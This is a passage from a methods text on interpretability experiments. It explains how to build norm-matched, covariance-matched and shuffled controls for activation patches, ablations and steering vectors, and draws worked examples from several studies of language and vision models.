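Here $\hat u$ is a unit vector orthogonal to $x$. The control $c$ has the same length as $\delta$, turns the activation by the same angle and gives it the same new norm. In a model with RMSNorm, it also moves the normalized activation by the same distance, measured before the gain is applied. To get $\hat u$, the experimenter draws a vector, subtracts its component along $x$ and rescales the remainder to unit length.

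The experiment uses 999 draws of each of three kinds of control, applying each drawn vector to all prompts. The patch raises the logit difference by 2.4 and produces a KL divergence of 0.90.

| Source of the control direction | Median rise in logit difference | 95th percentile | Draws at or above 2.4 | Median KL | Draws at or above 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic random | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
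| Covariance-matched random | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0 | 0.62 | 48 |
| Difference between two unrelated texts | 0.1 | 1.9 | 11 | 0.88 | 460 |

The patch seems to disrupt the output six times as much as its length would predict when compared with isotropic vectors. The disruption is ordinary when compared with differences between real texts, since 46 per cent of those draws disrupt the output at least as much. The effect on the choice of verb is still unusual (p = 12/1000). So the patch moves the output by a normal amount but in a specific direction, which KL divergence alone would not have shown.

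The next table repeats the comparison at smaller fractions of the patch, using only the differences between real texts.

| Fraction of the patch | Length | Angle | Rise in logit difference | 95th percentile of controls | Share of draws at or above the patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 9 | 6.4° | 0.0 | 0.1 | 41% |
| 0.5 | 18 | 13.0° | 0.3 | 0.3 | 5.6% |
| 0.75 | 27 | 19.6° | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.4% |
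| 1 | 36 | 26.0° | 2.4 | 1.9 | 1.1% |

The patch stands out most at three quarters of its full length, as we would expect from the dose-response curves for plateaus. Testing four strengths gives four chances of a low p-value, so the experimenter should choose the main strength in advance or correct for the number of tests.

### What to match

A control of equal norm rules out only the simplest alternative explanation, that any displacement of that size would have had the same effect. The table lists other quantities an experimenter can match.

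| Quantity held equal | Rival explanation it removes | Explanation that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Any displacement this long has this effect | The model is more sensitive to some directions than to others |
| Length and angle to the base activation | The real intervention turned or shortened the activation more | As above |
| Length after normalization and gain | The normalizer shrank the control but not the real displacement | Later layers have other gains |
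| Covariance | The real displacement lies where activations vary most | Any realistic change of content would do |
| Size of each coordinate | The real displacement uses a few large coordinates | A particular combination of signs matters |
| Number of heads, blocks or features | Changing this many parts is enough | The real parts are longer, or point the same way |
| KL divergence on unrelated text | The real vector disrupts all outputs more | The control overlaps with the direction under test |

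Two common controls preserve the coordinate magnitudes of the real displacement. Shuffling the coordinates keeps the same set of values but moves them to new positions. This preserves their sum, so LayerNorm subtracts the same mean from the control as from the real displacement. Flipping signs at random keeps each magnitude in its original position but changes the sum.

When an intervention covers several token positions, two patches can have the same total length but spread it differently over those positions. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem with SAE patches in *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*. An SAE's encoder assigns strengths to the feature directions, but a least-squares fit can assign different strengths that reconstruct the activation at least as well. The researchers built patches from both sets of strengths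 for the same group of features, then rescaled the least-squares patch to match the encoder patch.

One test compared two patches in Gemma-2-2B on 24 inputs to be completed with either "himself" or "herself". The patches were nearly parallel, but their norms were distributed differently over the tokens. Matching the total norm left an average gap of 0.085 logits between their effects. Matching the norm at each position reduced the gap to 0.012.

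On 304 new subject-verb inputs in Llama-3.1-8B, the best control was instead to scale the patch to give the same KL divergence from the unpatched output. This left an average gap of 0.021 logits, compared with 0.181 after matching total length. The encoder patch made the model prefer the donor's answer on 175 inputs. At equal total length, the least-squares patch failed to do so on 11 of these but did so on one other input. At equal KL divergence, the two patches led to the same decision on all 304 inputs.

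That agreement is partly built in, because the scaling uses the same outputs that the experiment then evaluates. Zhang and colleagues therefore use KL matching to diagnose the remaining disagreement, and don't assume that the encoder patch is correct. They also tried leaving the two answer words out of the KL divergence, which still helped on subject-verb agreement but made the gap in the gender task larger than it was with no rescaling.

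*SteerCheck* avoids the circularity by measuring KL divergence on neutral prompts unrelated to the behaviour. Vectors of equal length can disrupt the output by different amounts. Comparing vectors at equal divergence shows which one changes the behaviour more for the same amount of general disruption, though the result depends on the choice of neutral prompts.

### Where matching changed the conclusion

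MambaVision is an image classifier that combines attention with Mamba blocks, which process a sequence of image patches by updating a running state. Researchers can test what each kind of block contributes by applying mean ablation to it and measuring the loss of accuracy. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (Kousar and Zia, 2026) compares each ablation with a control that adds the displacement the ablation causes, but with its coordinates shuffled. The comparison used all 50,000 ImageNet validation images and ten shuffles per block.

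For single blocks in the smallest model, the control reduced accuracy by almost the same amount as the real ablation. The difference, averaged over 12 blocks, was −0.016 percentage points, with a 90 per cent interval from −0.044 to +0.016. Because a non-significant difference doesn't establish equality, Kousar and Zia tested whether this interval lay within a margin of 0.10 points, which they had set after a pilot run. The table gives the accuracy lost in some of the experiments.

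| Blocks ablated | Real ablation | Shuffled control |
|---|---|---|
| Attention block L2B4 | 1.13 | 1.29 |
| Attention block L3B3 | 0.23 | 0.04 |
| All six Mamba blocks | 3.90 | 1.80 |
| All six attention blocks | 20.58 | 7.81 |

Ablating L2B4 displaced the residual stream by 30 per cent of its length, the largest displacement for any block, and a shuffled displacement did at least as much damage there. Without the shuffled control, an ordinary ablation study would have named L2B4 the most important block. The damage also depended on where the displacement was applied. At a relative size of about 0.19, ablating one attention block reduced performance by 0.58 points and ablating one Mamba block reduced it by 0.08, and the shuffled controls reproduced this difference.

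The result for groups held with norm-matched controls. Removing all six attention blocks reduced performance by almost seven times the sum of their separate effects, far more than the control did. However, the control's effect depended on whether the blocks shared a shuffle. With a separate shuffle for each block, the control for the attention group reduced performance by only 4.22 points. Displacements that point the same way add up in the residual stream (two of length 5 make 10, compared with 7.1 at right angles), and separate shuffles destroy that alignment. Using the same shuffle for all blocks in a stage restores it and increases the reduction to 7.81 points.

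The single-block result shows that the ablation score is poor evidence about what a block computes, but the model may still use the block's output. The shuffled control leaves that output in place and adds an unrelated vector, so the real ablation could do harm by removing information while the control does equal harm by adding noise.

Kousar and Zia also checked that their method can detect an effect of content. In DeiT-Small, an image classifier that uses only attention, real ablations did up to 4.2 points more damage than their controls. But ablating one DeiT-Small layer does 2.10 points of damage on average, compared with 0.34 for a block in the smallest MambaVision, so the difference from the controls can be larger in DeiT-Small. Relative to the damage, the content effect was 0.20 in that MambaVision, close to the 0.24 in Swin-T, another attention-only model, and well below the 0.91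 in DeiT-Small.

A single shuffle would have been misleading in several places. In the largest MambaVision, three blocks appeared to have content effects of 0.12 to 0.14 points with one shuffle, but none was significant with ten. In the first block of Swin-T, the estimate fell from 1.65 points to 0.32.

### Where matching left the conclusion standing

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, asked whether a model's written reasoning uses the same internal features as its direct answer. They had five models answer each question with and without a chain of thought. They then deleted, from the direct-answer run, the SAE features that were active at the answer position in both runs, and measured how much the probability of the answer fell.

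As controls, Wang and colleagues deleted features that were active only in the direct-answer run. In one control, they aimed to delete as many features as in the real ablation. In another, they added features to the deleted set in random order until the deleted vector was about as long as the real one. They also deleted the same number of features with the largest activations, whether shared or not. The table gives the average fall in probability for four combinations of model and question set.

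| Model and questions | Shared features | Equal number | Equal length | Largest activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, school science | 0.810 | 0.066 | 0.069 | 0.819 |
| Qwen3-8B, logic | 0.642 | 0.172 | 0.141 | 0.678 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, school science | 0.371 | 0.195 | 0.173 | 0.366 |
| Qwen3-8B, arithmetic | 0.169 | 0.096 | 0.066 | 0.188 |

Matching the length gave much the same result as matching the number and didn't change the conclusion. Wang and colleagues describe the control effects as close to zero, which fits Gemma, but in Llama the equal-length control had almost half the effect of the shared features.

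Some of the controls may have had too few features. On the school science questions, Llama averaged 13.5 shared features but only 5.2 that were active in the direct answer alone. That is usually too few to build a control with the same number of features, and may be too few to match the norm. Undersized controls would exaggerate the relative effect of the shared features. Qwen had enough features on the arithmetic questions, with 67 active only in the direct answer and 33 shared, and the shared features still had about 1.8 times the effect of the number-matched control and 2.6 times that of the norm-matched control.

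The last column is harder to square with the interpretation, because deleting the features with the largest activations had about as much effect as deleting the shared ones. The shared features may therefore matter because their activations are large, rather than because the reasoning reuses them. Matching total length doesn't settle this, since many weak features can add up to the same length as a few strong ones.

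In *Encoded Early, Used Late*, Okamoto and Sarti (2026) used a random control to interpret a near-zero effect. They had Llama-3.3-70B play both speakers in 28 conversations about research plans, with personas ranging from high-school student to professor. A linear classifier predicted the partner's level of expertise most accurately from the model's activations at layer 8 of 80, where it reached 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 25 per cent for guessing.

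They then took pairs of conversations that differed in the partner's expertise and added the difference in activations at one layer. They used a classifier at the last sampled layer to measure how much of the change arrived there, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). Adding the difference at layer 8 gave 0.01, and adding it at layer 36 gave 0.86. Adding it at the measured layer itself gave an average of 1.01, so the scale was sound. A random vector with the same norm produced no comparable rise with depth.

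Matching didn't change the conclusion here either, and it supports the late effect better than the early null. The random control makes it unlikely that just any displacement at layer 36 would make the classifier report the other level of expertise. At layer 8, we would expect a random vector to score near zero whether or not the model uses expertise there, because nothing makes it point towards the right class. A more useful control would be a displacement of equal length at layer 8 that is known to reach the last layer. If Okamoto and Sarti changed only the final position, the null could also arise because later layers could still read the original partner's messages from earlier positions.

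One of their output measures also needs checking. Late patches replaced about a third of the five most probable next tokens, yet the reported KL divergences were around $10^{-8}$. A divergence that small could change the top five only if the tokens that swapped places had almost equal probabilities.

*Target-Token Asymmetry Can Masquerade as Depth Specialization* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an effect that survived norm matching but had a different cause from the one it suggested. Li and colleagues perturbed either the first or the last third of a model's layers by moving each activation 20 per cent of the way towards the average at its position. They then compared the loss of accuracy in predicting the token three places ahead on solutions to school mathematics problems and on Wikipedia articles. A positive score means that early perturbations, relative to late ones, reduced accuracy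 more on mathematics than on Wikipedia, which researchers might take to mean that early layers specialize in mathematics.

The norm of this perturbation depends on how far the activations lie from their average, and that distance can differ between the two kinds of text. Li and colleagues therefore repeated the test with perturbations of equal norm.

| Model | Original score | With equal norms | Without whitespace targets |
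|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.025 | +0.027 | −0.025 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | +0.043 | +0.040 | −0.033 |
| Gemma-2-2B | +0.042 | +0.040 | −0.013 |

Equalizing the norms barely changed the score, but excluding targets that consist only of whitespace reversed its sign. Such targets make up 8 to 10 per cent of the mathematics text and less than 3 per cent of the Wikipedia text. The late perturbation made the models predict a single space at 70 to 91 per cent of positions in the mathematics text. This raised their accuracy on whitespace there from about 2 per cent to between 79 and 95 per cent, so the perturbation seemed to do little harm to mathematics. A norm-matched control can't detect this kind of error, because the error comes from what the experiment scores.

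The same study shows why testing one strength isn't enough. One version of the experiment blended in activations from another text and scored the next token. Llama's score was +0.013 with 5 per cent blending, −0.031 with 10 per cent and +0.025 with 15 per cent, and all three intervals excluded zero. Gemma's score changed sign in the same way. An experimenter who tested only one of these strengths could have confidently reported either a positive or a negative effect, depending on the strength chosen.

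### How matching can mislead

Isotropic controls are too easy to beat, as the dispute over SAE reconstruction errors showed. *SteerCheck* measured how easy they are to beat, using controls with the same KL divergence on neutral text as the steering vector. The vector, which steers Qwen3-14B away from agreeing with false claims, raised the test score by 4.23.

| Control | 95th percentile of its effects | Draws with a larger effect than the steering vector |
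|---|---|---|
| Isotropic random | 2.35 | 0 of 320 |
| Random within the eight main components | 3.84 | 0 of 320 |
| Steering vector rebuilt with random signs | 4.12 | 4 of 320 |

The steering vector beats the isotropic controls by a wide margin but the rebuilt vectors only narrowly. However, the four rebuilt vectors that had a larger effect than the steering vector all had a cosine of 0.80 or more with it, so they were nearly copies of it. Reporting each control's cosine with the real direction lets readers see whether the control was too weak or too similar. A vector built for a different concept is often a better test than either an isotropic control or a rebuilt vector, as the equal-length function vectors in Qwen showed.

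Outlier dimensions can account for most of the length being matched. Suppose a patch has a length of 100, with 99.5 in one outlier dimension and 10 in all the others together. An isotropic control of length 100 puts nearly all of its length in the ordinary coordinates, about ten times as much as the patch does. If the next layer's gain nearly removes the outlier, the control is far more disruptive than the patch and can hide a real effect. If the patch instead changes the ordinary coordinates and a covariance-matched control puts most of its length in the outlier, the control is too weak and makes the patch look special. Matching the outlier part and the remainder separately avoids both errors.

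Shuffling coordinates can have the same problem, because it moves large values into coordinates where the model normally has small ones. Kousar and Zia point to the first layer of DeiT-Small, where the shuffled control caused a drop of 10.1 points and the real ablation a drop of only 1.4. Flipping signs keeps the large values in place, but it fails when one coordinate dominates. If that coordinate holds 90 per cent of the squared length, the flipped vector has a cosine of at least 0.8 with either the original displacement or its opposite, so it's hardly a random control.

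Unusually large coordinates should be checked for in the displacement rather than in the activation. In some of MambaVision's attention blocks, the largest coordinates of the output were 5 to 9 times the median, but the largest coordinates of the ablation displacement were only about twice the median. A large coordinate that is nearly constant stays close to its mean, so mean ablation changes it by only a small fraction of its size.

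Matching norms can also remove a size difference that is part of the finding. A steering vector is an average of paired differences, and differences that point in opposing directions cancel, so the vector's length depends on how well they agree. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that individual differences had similar lengths across datasets, while the lengths of their averages varied widely. The individual differences were visibly longer relative to their average for some datasets than for others, and the order of the datasets followed how well steering worked.

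For example, suppose the individual differences have length 10 for two concepts, but the average has length 8 for one and 2 for the other. Scaling both averages to 8 quadruples the second. The experiment then compares the directions fairly, but it no longer reflects that the model represents the first contrast much more consistently. It also pushes the second direction four times as far as a typical pair of prompts does. Matching lengths loses information in ablation experiments too. L2B4 may matter to MambaVision partly because it writes so much to the residual stream, and a control of equal length doesn't test that. Reporting the unscaled effects and lengths next to the matched comparison keeps this information.
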